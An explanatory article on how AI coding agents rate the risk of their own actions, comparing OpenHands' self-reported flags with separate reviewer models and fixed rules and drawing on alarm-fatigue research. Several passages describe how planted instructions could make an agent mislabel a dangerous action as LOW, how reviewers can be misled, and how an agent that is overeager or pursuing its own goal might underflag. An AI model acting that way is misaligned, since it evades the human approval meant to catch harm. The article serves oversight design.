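# Keeping AI agents' self-reported risk flags credible

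## What a self-reported risk flag is and how it is used

A self-reported risk flag is a label that an AI agent attaches to one of its own actions, before the action runs, to mark how dangerous it is. The label is usually one of a few ordered severity levels, such as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. Software reads the label and either lets the action run or waits for a person to approve it. The open-source coding agent OpenHands can work this way. The weakness is that the same program proposes the action and rates its danger.

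An agent can overflag, giving actions a higher severity level than they deserve, or underflag, giving them too low a level or no flag. People who see HIGH on one harmless action after another have little reason to keep reading the flags. When an agent underflags a dangerous action, it can run without anyone having looked at it.

### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

An AI agent of this kind is a large language model plus the software around it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, calls that software the harness. It includes the loop that repeatedly calls the model, the tools, and the safety controls.

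The model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies the details. For example, the call might name a tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and supply the command to run. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness checks the message against the tool's schema, which lists the fields a call must contain, then executes the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model reads the result and writes the next call.

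Before a tool call is executed, the software can show the user an approval prompt describing the action and wait for the user to accept or refuse it. Prompting before every action would be cautious, but agents take many actions. Wang and colleagues replayed the logs of 433 runs on a benchmark of real software bugs, which held 39,870 events, or about 92 per run. An action and its result count as separate events, so working on one bug can easily take forty actions. Users tend to say yes when they face that many prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of them. A risk flag is a way to choose the few actions that warrant a prompt.

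### One action through OpenHands

In OpenHands, the flag is a field in the tool call. *Security*, the architecture page for the feature, shows the flag's route using the sample command `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, which deletes a folder of temporary files and its contents without asking for confirmation.

Before the agent starts work, OpenHands adds a mandatory field named `security_risk` to the schema of every tool except those that only read. The model also receives standing instructions that explain when to use each value. When the model writes a call, it fills in both the command and the risk field, which is HIGH in this example. The harness extracts the value from the call and stores it with the action. `LLMSecurityAnalyzer` then returns the stored value to the code that decides whether to prompt the user.

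The component does no analysis of its own, despite its name. According to OpenHands' programming reference, it checks whether the model set a value and passes that value on. If the model left the field out, the result is UNKNOWN. Only the model judges the risk, and it does so while writing the command. This design is attractive because the rating needs no second model call and adds no delay, and because the model can draw on the context of the whole task.

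The four values have these definitions on the architecture page, and the last column gives the default outcome:

| Value | What it covers | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | Reading, with no change to anything | Reading a file, listing a folder, searching | Runs |
| MEDIUM | Changes to the user's data | Editing or creating files, calls to other programs' interfaces (API calls) | Runs |
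| HIGH | Dangerous operations | Deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | Waits for approval |
| UNKNOWN | No rating, or no clear one | Complex commands, ambiguous operations | Waits for approval |

The confirmation policy determines whether an action runs immediately or requires confirmation, based on its risk value. By default, actions rated at or above the threshold of HIGH require confirmation, while LOW and MEDIUM actions run without it. UNKNOWN isn't ranked with the other values, so a separate setting governs it, and by default it also requires confirmation. A developer can lower the threshold to MEDIUM, in which case every file edit brings up a prompt, or choose a policy that requires confirmation for every action or for none.

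The agent pauses when an action needs approval. OpenHands' developer guide to the feature, *Security & Action Confirmation*, includes a sample program that displays a notice that the pending actions "were flagged as HIGH RISK", followed by the question "Do you want to execute them anyway?" Above the question, the program shows the first hundred characters of each action and a summary, if the model wrote one. The user therefore judges the action largely by the agent's own label and description. If the user refuses, the agent receives a message saying so and may try a safer route.

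The table rates deleting files as HIGH, so the label on the sample command, `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, is correct. But losing temporary files usually does little harm, and a user who approves such deletions all day learns very little from the label. The table sorts actions by kind of operation, while the user cares about the harm that follows. The guide defines the same four values by impact, with HIGH meaning "significant security impact". Its sample policy for organisations that want their own rules rates network access as HIGH, although the table above rates API calls, which commonly go over a network, as MEDIUM. Nobody can show that an agent overflags or underflags without first settling which definition applies.

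The model writes the risk label as text, so anything that influences the model's text can influence the label. OpenHands' demonstration script, for example, tells the agent to print "hello world" and asks it, in capitals, to mark the action as high risk. An attacker could similarly hide an instruction in a web page or a file telling the agent to mark an action as LOW.

OpenHands concedes in the guide that the model "can be manipulated" and that encoding tricks can hide a dangerous command from it. The project therefore now also supplies separate raters. A separate rater is a rule, program or second model that rates the actions an agent proposes. One of the OpenHands raters searches for known dangerous patterns, and another for dangerous combinations, such as downloading a script and running it straight away. A developer can combine these raters with the agent's self-rating. The highest rating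 is then used, so a rule can raise the agent's LOW to HIGH but can't lower its HIGH. Combining ratings this way can correct only underflagging, and each extra rater may add false alarms.

### How other coding agents rate actions

In their July 2026 study of eleven systems, Barbaste and colleagues describe only one, OpenHands, in which the agent rates the severity of its own actions.

Three of the others use a second model. OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. It requests approval to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a mode in which that request goes to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer gets a compact transcript and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. Claude Code has a model-based classifier between its fixed rules and a prompt to the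 user, at least in the March 2026 snapshot of its code that Barbaste and colleagues examined. Hermes, from Nous Research, has an optional check in which another model answers "approve", "deny" or "escalate".

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), the OpenAI team that built the Codex reviewer, argue for splitting the roles between two models. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, and they say this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer has a narrower job. If they are right, the argument applies directly to OpenHands, where a truthful HIGH stops the agent from continuing the task. However, in adversarial tests the team also found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

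Four more systems rely on fixed rules or on modes that the user selects:

- Google's Gemini CLI has four modes, which range from read-only planning to automatic approval of everything.
- Mistral Vibe compares each call with lists of permissions and patterns, and it always asks before writing to certain sensitive files.
- OpenCode parses each shell command and matches it against rules, but by default it allows nearly everything inside the project folder.
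- OpenClaw, a personal assistant that hands coding tasks to other agents, ties permissions to the role of whoever is connected and requires approval for some actions.

Rules are harder to manipulate than a model, and they give the same result every time, but they take little account of what the user asked for. For example, the same command to delete a folder could be exactly what the user wants in one case and a disaster in another.

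The last three systems have few of these features. Pi runs its built-in tools without asking the user, and its developers argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Aider can ask the user for confirmation but does not rate risk. Mini-SWE-Agent mainly limits steps, cost and running time, and has an optional confirmation mode.

Barbaste and colleagues compared how the systems are built but did not test them against one another. Their count shows that most developers chose something other than self-rating, or nothing, but it does not show whether self-rating performs worse.

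### Credible, calibrated and diluted flags

A flag is credible when its readers have good reason to act on it and do act on it, though either condition can hold without the other.

The first is calibration, the match between the severity an agent reports and the severity someone finds when they check. If an agent's flags are calibrated, most of the actions it marks HIGH turn out to be severe, and almost none of the ones it marks LOW do. An auditor can establish this from a log of actions, without talking to users.

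The second concerns the readers. A flag is diluted when the agent has used it so often on minor risks that it no longer changes what they do. Detecting this requires watching how people respond, because a log of labels cannot show it. An agent that marks every deletion HIGH could match the OpenHands table perfectly and still teach its users to click "yes" automatically. Users might also keep approving everything after months of pointless prompts, even if developers have since fixed the agent's overflagging.

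Three quantities describe how well a set of flags identifies dangerous actions. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the agent flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous. Precision is the one users experience, because it determines how often an interruption was worthwhile.

### A running example

The following numbers are illustrative. They come from no measurement, and later sections use them again.

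Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, a base rate of 0.2%. A "flag" here means a label at or above the confirmation threshold, which triggers a prompt. The agent flags 16 of the 20 dangerous actions. It also flags 5% of the 9,980 harmless actions in the first version of this example, but only 0.4% of them in the second.

| | 5% of harmless actions flagged | 0.4% of harmless actions flagged |
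|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 499 | 40 |
| All flags | 515 | 56 |
| Precision | about 3% | about 29% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Dangerous actions that run without a prompt | 4 | 4 |

An agent that wrongly flags only one harmless action in twenty sounds careful. But there are 499 harmless actions for each dangerous one, and 5% of a very large group swamps 80% of a tiny one. The general relation is:

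precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the agent flags. For the first version this gives 0.0016 ÷ (0.0016 + 0.0499), or about 3%.

Both versions let the same four dangerous actions through, but the first gives the person reading the prompts about 31 false alarms for each real danger, while the second gives two or three. If each prompt takes half a minute to read properly, reading them all takes more than four hours in the first version and just under half an hour in the second.

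Detecting more of the dangerous actions would barely reduce the crowding. Even if the agent in the first version caught all 20, precision would rise only to about 4%. Precision here depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, which would have to be very low. For half of the flags to be correct at 80% recall, the agent could wrongly flag no more than 16 of the 9,980 harmless actions, or 0.16%. Precision is not a useful target by itself, though, because an agent that flagged only the most blatant of the 20 dangerous actions would have 100% precision and let the other 19 run.

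The assumptions are not far-fetched. Anthropic reports that its separate classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the same rate as in the second version. For the base rate, the nearest comparison is a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, which Trębacz and colleagues also call illustrative. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval, and the reviewer refused seven of the 720. Under manual approval, a person would have faced all 720 prompts. If the seven refusals stand for the dangerous actions, only about 1% of those prompts would have been for dangerous actions, a lower precision than in either column of the table. But a refusal is only a rough stand-in for danger, and the reviewer never saw the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox.

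## Four views on how to keep flags credible

A developer who wants credible flags has to decide how readily the agent should flag an action and who should rate its risk. Alarm designers have traditionally warned whenever in doubt, while critics of product warnings argue for warning rarely. OpenHands lets the agent rate its own actions, while Anthropic and OpenAI use a separate model. A developer can combine either approach to flagging with either choice of rater.

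Choosing how readily to flag is hard only because raters make mistakes. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) examine yes-or-no decisions in fields from cancer screening to aircraft inspection. They distinguish between accuracy (how well a rater tells dangerous cases from harmless ones) and the threshold (how much evidence a rater needs to say "yes"). Better accuracy can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, but moving the threshold at a fixed accuracy reduces one only by increasing the other. In their illustration, a radiologist who follows up every mammogram with at least a 5% chance of cancer finds 80 of 100 cancers and alarms 20 of 100 healthy women. With a 2% threshold, the radiologist finds 95 of the cancers but alarms 50 of the healthy women.

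Of the two versions of the 10,000-action example, everyone would choose the more accurate one, which has fewer false alarms. The dispute is over whether the agent should flag more than the 56 actions it flags in that version. If it also flagged 400 doubtful actions, two of them dangerous, a person would see 18 of the 20 dangerous actions instead of 16, but precision would fall from 29% to 4%.

### Flag whenever in doubt

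Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, call the traditional answer the fail-safe approach, in which designers minimise misses and accept the false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) explains that designers do this because they usually assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Swets and colleagues sum up the choice in aircraft wing inspection as "lives versus dollars": a technician who misses a crack may cause the deaths of many passengers, while one who reports a crack that isn't there takes a plane out of service unnecessarily.

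The same reasoning gives a rule for flags. Let p be the chance that an action does harm, L the loss if it does, q the chance that the reader acts on a flag and prevents the harm, and c the cost of interrupting the reader. Without a flag, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the interruption costs c for certain, and the harm still happens if the reader fails to act, so the expected cost is c + p × L × (1 − q). Flagging is the cheaper option when:

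p × L × q > c

This example keeps the earlier assumption that a prompt takes half a minute to read and counts time in half-minutes, so c is 1. It also assumes that each dangerous action would take eight hours to repair, so L is 960, and that readers act on 90% of the flags that matter. Two of the 400 doubtful actions are dangerous, so p is 0.5%. The expected saving per flag is 0.005 × 960 × 0.9, or about 4.3 half-minutes, and reading the prompt takes one. The agent should therefore flag all 400, although 398 of those flags will be false alarms. The reader spends an extra 3 hours 20 minutes on prompts and saves, on average, more than 14 hours of repairs. The flags would take more time than they save only if each dangerous action took less than about two hours to repair.

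The fail-safe rule calls for many more prompts when the possible losses are larger. In the version with 56 flags, four dangerous actions remain among the 9,944 that the agent does not flag. If a dangerous action took more than about 23 hours to repair, it would be worth prompting the user for all 9,944. Repairing a damaged production database could easily take that long. Taken literally, then, the rule can lead back to a prompt before every action, which risk flags are supposed to avoid.

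The rarity of danger pulls the other way. In the short rule, p already combines the base rate with whatever the rater knows about the particular action. Swets and colleagues give a formula that separates them, which engineers derived in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. In the language of flags, it is:

S = (harmless actions ÷ dangerous actions) × (gain from not flagging a harmless action ÷ gain from flagging a dangerous one)

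S measures how strong the evidence of danger must be before the agent should flag an action. If S is 5, the evidence must be at least five times more likely to come from a dangerous action than from a harmless one. The example has 499 harmless actions for each dangerous one. With an eight-hour loss, S is 499 × 1 ÷ 863, or about 0.6, so the agent should flag even some actions that look safer than average. With a one-hour loss, S rises to about 4.7, and the agent needs real evidence of danger. A low base rate raises S and a high loss lowers it, so knowing that a miss is worse than a false alarm isn't enough to set the threshold.

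People who buy and build alarms often leave out half of this calculation. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but set no limit on false alarms, and manufacturers went along with it. When danger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. The US Federal Aviation Administration considered a luggage scanner that would detect 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags, producing an estimated five million false alarms for each real find. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars: even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) attribute much of the neglect of automated systems to false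 alarms, which often occurred because designers had ignored the base rate.

The fail-safe approach has another advantage, which the short rule leaves out. Wickens and Colcombe distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, carrying on with other work when it is silent. Fewer misses make reliance safer. In the example, flagging the 400 doubtful actions halves the chance that an unflagged action is dangerous, from about 0.04% to 0.02%. Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots on a simulated collision display and concluded that some increase in false alarms is justified, because alerts that miss conflicts seem to be harmful. However, the pilots complied less as false alarms increased, and the fail-safe calculation ignores that possibility.

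### Flag rarely

That calculation treats q as fixed, so readers act on 90% of the flags that matter whether they see 56 or 456. In *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019) speculate that each additional warning makes people pay less attention to the earlier ones. Their example is a mother who gives her child a hundred warnings, from looking both ways before crossing the street to never playing in puddles. The puddle warning may spare the child wet clothes and a worse cold, but it may do more harm than good if it makes the child even slightly less attentive to the street.

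Robinson and colleagues worry about an alarm that sounds the same for a wolf and for a puppy. A puppy can bite, so the warning is true. But puppies are much more common than wolves, and people soon learn to ignore a warning that nearly always means a puppy. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, by contrast, the alarms are false, a problem that Robinson and colleagues think hardly affects government warnings in most countries. The chapter's main example is California's Proposition 65, a law that requires similar warnings for very different levels of chemical risk. Another example is the prospectus for a company's first sale of shares, which may list dozens of risks and leave investors unable to pick out the serious ones.

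The HIGH label on `rm -rf /tmp/cache` is a puppy warning: correct under the OpenHands table, but about a trivial loss.

If Robinson and colleagues are right, the flagging rule needs another term. Suppose the agent has already flagged k dangerous actions, and one more flag lowers the chance that the reader acts on any of them by a small amount, d. The new flag then takes away k × d × L of the protection that the others provided. It is worth adding only if:

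p × L × q > c + k × d × L

The table shows what happens to the 400 doubtful flags when q stays the same and when it falls.

| | 56 flags, q = 90% | 456 flags, q = 90% | 456 flags, q = 80% | 456 flags, q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Dangerous actions stopped, on average | 14.4 | 16.2 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Dangerous actions that go ahead | 5.6 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
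| Time spent reading prompts | 28 minutes | 3 h 48 min | 3 h 48 min | 3 h 48 min |

If q stays at 90%, the fail-safe view is right. If q falls to 80%, the user reads 400 more prompts and is no safer. If it falls to 60%, the user stops fewer dangerous actions than before, even though the agent flags more of them. The fall from 90% to 80% is only 0.025 percentage points per added flag, far too little for anyone to notice from one prompt to the next.

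The added term also weakens the best argument for flagging when in doubt, the size of the loss, because L now appears on both sides of the condition. When L is very large, the interruption itself hardly matters, L cancels out, and the condition becomes p × q > k × d. Raising the stakes no longer strengthens the case for a doubtful flag, because existing flags protect against losses that are just as large.

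Flagging puppies, which are real but minor problems, does worse still, because it prevents small losses while making the reader more likely to miss large ones. Suppose the 400 doubtful actions are instead 400 deletions, each certain to lose the user two minutes, or four half-minutes. Under the simple rule these deserve flags, because 1 × 4 × 0.9 is 3.6, which is more than the one half-minute it takes to read a flag. But suppose the extra flags also lower q, the chance that the reader stops a flagged action, from 90% to 80% for every flag. The new flags save 1,280 half-minutes and take 400 to read, but the reader fails to stop another 1.6 of the serious actions, which loses 1,536 half-minutes. Overall, the user loses about five and a half hours.

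Robinson and colleagues also count the harm done when people heed a warning they shouldn't, which neither version of the rule includes. They sort people by whether a product does them more good than harm and by whether the warning makes them stop using it. A warning benefits only people who ought to stop and do. It harms those who stop needlessly, and it may worry those who carry on. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration advised pregnant women and others of childbearing age to avoid fish that are high in mercury. One analysis described in the chapter found that the households at risk bought less seafood of every kind, losing the benefits of the safe fish too, and put the health loss at about $30 per household. Had they switched to low-mercury fish, they would have gained $587. Similarly, a user who sees an agent's HIGH flag may refuse a harmless action that the task needed. The cost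 c should include that risk as well as the half-minute of reading.

Robinson and colleagues want regulators to set a cutoff above which a product carries a warning, and to word warnings so that people can tell roughly how large the risk is. Even with a well-chosen cutoff, a label alone doesn't show whether a product is just above the line or many times worse. For agents, this is an argument for using HIGH sparingly and flagging small risks as MEDIUM or LOW rather than omitting them.

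### Let the agent rate itself

Both versions of the rule need an estimate of p and L for each action, and the agent may have the best information for making one. That is the main argument for the OpenHands design, in which the model assesses risk in context while it writes the action. For example, deleting a folder called `build` risks almost nothing if the agent created it five minutes earlier and can create it again, but might destroy someone's work if the folder was there before the agent started. The agent's context may show which is true, while a rule that matches the text of the command can't distinguish the two cases.

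A separate model can lack this information too. Anthropic acknowledges that its own classifier has this problem because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's tool calls. If the agent cancels a job using an identifier the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it, although any lookup would be in the agent's context.

A self-rating also needs no extra model call, so it is practical to use on every action that could change something. Anthropic's design, by contrast, lets file edits inside the project run without a classifier check, partly to avoid the delay. OpenHands also keeps security decisions in the event history, so an auditor can later compare the labels with what the actions did.

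The agent can rate the severity of each action, and the developer, who can observe the users, can set the threshold for asking them to confirm. The agent then doesn't need to know how many flags a user has already seen that day or how tired of them the user is, which it can't judge when rating one action at a time. This arrangement works only if the agent's severity levels keep a stable meaning. If the agent starts marking doubtful actions HIGH instead of MEDIUM, it in effect lowers the threshold the developer set.

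### Use fixed rules or a separate rater

The case against self-rating is that it is likely to fail on the very actions that most need a flag. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each of them can corrupt the label too:

- The agent may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. It then rates the action LOW in good faith, because the label and the action rest on the same false belief.
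- It may be overeager, for example using a password it happened to find. Whatever made that seem a reasonable step also makes it seem a safe one.
- An attacker may have planted instructions that steer the label along with the action.
- The agent may be pursuing a goal of its own, in which case it has a motive to rate the action LOW. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

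A separate rater doesn't necessarily share the agent's mistake or its motive. In Anthropic's design, fixed rules first allow tools that can't change anything, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which judges them without reading the agent's explanations. A broad rule can defeat this check. For example, a user who has given blanket permission to run Python has permitted anything a Python program can do. The automatic mode suspends such permissions, although Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete.

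The classifier's two stages show how a real system trades misses against false alarms. The first is a fast filter instructed to "err on the side of blocking". It wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter stopped, which lowers the false-alarm rate to the 0.4% mentioned earlier but raises the total miss rate to 17%. With the 10,000 actions of the running example, the filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms and catch between 18 and 19 of the 20 dangerous actions. Both stages together would raise 40 false alarms and catch between 16 and 17. The slower stage therefore removes about 800 false alarms and lets through roughly two more dangerous actions, a ratio not far from the invented one of two in 400. The comparison is rough because the 52 dangerous actions are a small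 sample and come from a different set of sessions than the harmless ones.

Anthropic thus uses the fail-safe approach in the first stage, where it causes little trouble. Another run of a model reads those flags and does not get bored, so q should not fall as the flags multiply. Even after the second stage, a blocked action doesn't normally interrupt a person. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, and the user hears about it only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Medicine has a similar arrangement. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cutoffs for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower cutoff, treats above the higher one, and orders a test in between. An agent's developer could likewise send the doubtful 400 to a second model instead of prompting the user or letting them all run.

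The separate rater's weakness is context, as supporters of self-rating would expect. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. It isn't obvious that self-rating would do better, since the agent had read the same request and chosen to overwrite the history.

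### Where the views part

The dispute over how readily to flag depends mostly on whether q falls, and how fast. Swets and colleagues report that US aviation officials have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. For the agent with 456 flags, about one flag in 25 would be true. The fail-safe rule holds, and the doubtful actions are worth flagging, if people keep reading carefully when so few flags are true, but not if their attention drops by even ten percentage points.

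Severity levels might make the choice unnecessary. If people respond just as strongly to HIGH after seeing many MEDIUM labels, the agent can mention small risks freely and save HIGH for serious ones. But each level also needs a consequence. Under the OpenHands defaults, an action rated MEDIUM runs without a prompt, so a doubtful action gets no more scrutiny than one rated LOW. Readers also need to know what the levels mean. Robinson and colleagues describe how the US Department of Homeland Security borrowed a colour-coded scale that had worked for forest fires and applied it to terrorism, where nobody had reliable base rates. The department eventually replaced the scale with more informative advisories.

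Supporters of self-rating assume that an agent will report risks candidly, but that depends on what its developers reward. An agent trained to finish tasks has a reason to avoid a label that stops its work, and one trained mainly not to miss dangers has a reason to mark everything HIGH. Even a candid agent may judge severity poorly, in which case its richer context helps little. Self-rating should be judged by comparing the agent's errors with those of a separate rater that has less context but does not share the agent's mistakes.

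Regular audits could make either kind of rater usable despite its biases, because a developer who knows that the actions an agent rates HIGH are usually MEDIUM can correct for that. But it is hard to find enough dangerous actions to check. If 0.2% of actions are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 contains an average of two dangerous actions.

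## Whether repeated false alarms make people ignore true ones

Whether an agent should flag doubtful actions depends largely on whether q, the chance that a reader acts on a flag that matters, falls as the number of flags grows. Most of the evidence on q comes from outside AI, including browser warnings, clinical reminders, tornado and air-raid alerts, and air traffic control. The findings conflict, partly because people can become less responsive for two different reasons.

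People may learn that an alarm is usually wrong and discount it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may also habituate, which means they respond less to a signal because it is repeated, whether or not it is right. A developer could fix the first problem by making flags more accurate. Habituation would continue even if every flag were accurate, so the developer would have to reduce the number of flags or change how they look.

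Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, mention probability matching as one form the cry-wolf effect could take. People who do this respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be worth acting on. A reader who did this without looking at the actions themselves would act on 29% of the flags in the better version of the running example and 3% in the worse one. Each version flags 16 dangerous actions, so the reader would stop about 4.6 of them in the better version and 0.5 in the worse one. Someone who looks at each action should do much better than that, so a lot depends on whether people keep looking.

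### Warnings in browsers and on phones

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome to see how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page, and the user could either leave the site or click through to it. Some of the warnings were for sites on a list of known malware (harmful software) or phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords). These were almost never false alarms, and users heeded most of them. Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings and 9.1% of phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%.

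They were less obedient about certificates, the files that a website uses to prove its identity. A faulty certificate can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set it up badly. Users clicked through 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Within Chrome, they clicked through the commonest error most often and fastest:

| Certificate error in Chrome | Share of certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time in which users clicked through about half |
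|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of warning fatigue. That explanation fits, but the errors differ in more than how often they occur. A site whose certificate comes from an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular users expect it, while an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before.

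The gap between the two browsers is also a poor measure of fatigue, because Firefox by default remembers a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome, at the time, asked again on each visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who heeds the warning for one faulty site and visits another nine times. That person clicks through nine of ten warnings in Chrome but one of two in Firefox, for the same behaviour. Approval rates for agents' prompts have the same defect if the software offers a "don't ask again" button.

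Researchers have to follow the same people over time to observe their attention fading. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies that did this. In the first, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days and saw 260 images a day, 160 of which were security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas declined as the images repeated. The participants' eyes also settled on fewer points, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

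A person who recognises a warning needs less time to read it, so looking at it less isn't necessarily a mistake. The second experiment therefore measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had tested them on the list.

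The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, and 37% of the warnings included a forbidden item. Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% by the end. For a second group, the store kept changing the warning's colours, symbols and animation, and the rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%.

This result suggests that accuracy alone may not keep flags credible. The students saw very few warnings, and those warnings were right more often than the flags in the better version of the running example, yet students still came to ignore nearly half of them. The apps were safe, so ignoring a warning did no harm, and the students may have grown tired of the assignment. But both groups had the same assignment, which suggests that about 21 of the 32 points lost came from the warnings' unchanging design.

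The speed of the decline matters too. Each student saw about 71 warnings, so with the fixed design the rejection rate fell by about 0.45 percentage points per warning. In the earlier example, a doubtful flag saved 4.3 half-minutes and took one to read, while each of the 16 dangerous actions already flagged would take 960 to repair. The doubtful flag therefore stops being worthwhile once it lowers q by more than:

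(4.3 − 1) ÷ (16 × 960) = 0.0002, or about 0.02 percentage points

The students' response fell about twenty times faster than that, and about seven times faster even with the changing design. The comparison is crude, since students choosing free apps have little in common with an engineer guarding a database. But even a much slower decline in real work could be enough to defeat the case for the 400 doubtful flags.

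### Reminders in clinics

Doctors dismiss most of the alerts that their record systems produce. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations. One was overload, where a clinician gets too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other was desensitisation, where people stop responding to a particular alert after seeing it many times. Three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York contained 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

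Ancker and colleagues' evidence favoured overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Separately, acceptance was 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. Seeing more patients made no difference to acceptance. The study used repeats as a stand-in for useless alerts because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand.

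Clinicians showed no sign of becoming desensitised to six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so any general habituation might have happened before the new reminders arrived.

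The overload result also has weaknesses. A doctor can fit only a limited number of tests and vaccines into one visit, so the share of reminders accepted could fall as reminders increase, even if the doctor read every one carefully. Some dismissals are also correct. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts.

Earlier studies of how people respond to repeated alerts and messages had mixed results. Pharmacists at one hospital dismissed 93% of alerts before the hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, a real but small improvement. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week lowered the odds that a recipient could recall a message's content by 41%. Doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation.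 However, a systematic review of drug alerts found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors dismissed.

Newer reviews mostly report that frequent alerts do harm, but their evidence seldom isolates the cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review from March 2026, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff ignored the alarms or deliberately switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review of medication alerts, describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the study relied partly on self-reports, and busy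 wards may produce both more alerts and more overrides.

Asking people how tired they are of alerts can also mislead. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, includes a clinician who felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false. Weather researchers call this share the false-alarm ratio, which equals one minus precision. It differs from the false-alarm rate in the running example. Because the ratio varies from place to place, researchers can study whether people respond less in areas with more false alarms.

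*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas using casualty records from 1986 onward. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, even after adjusting for the frequency and strength of tornadoes and the length of advance warning. Simmons later described the finding to The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and saw merit in issuing fewer false alarms despite the risk of missing a storm. Deaths are better evidence than questionnaire answers, but the records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms might differ in ways the model left out.

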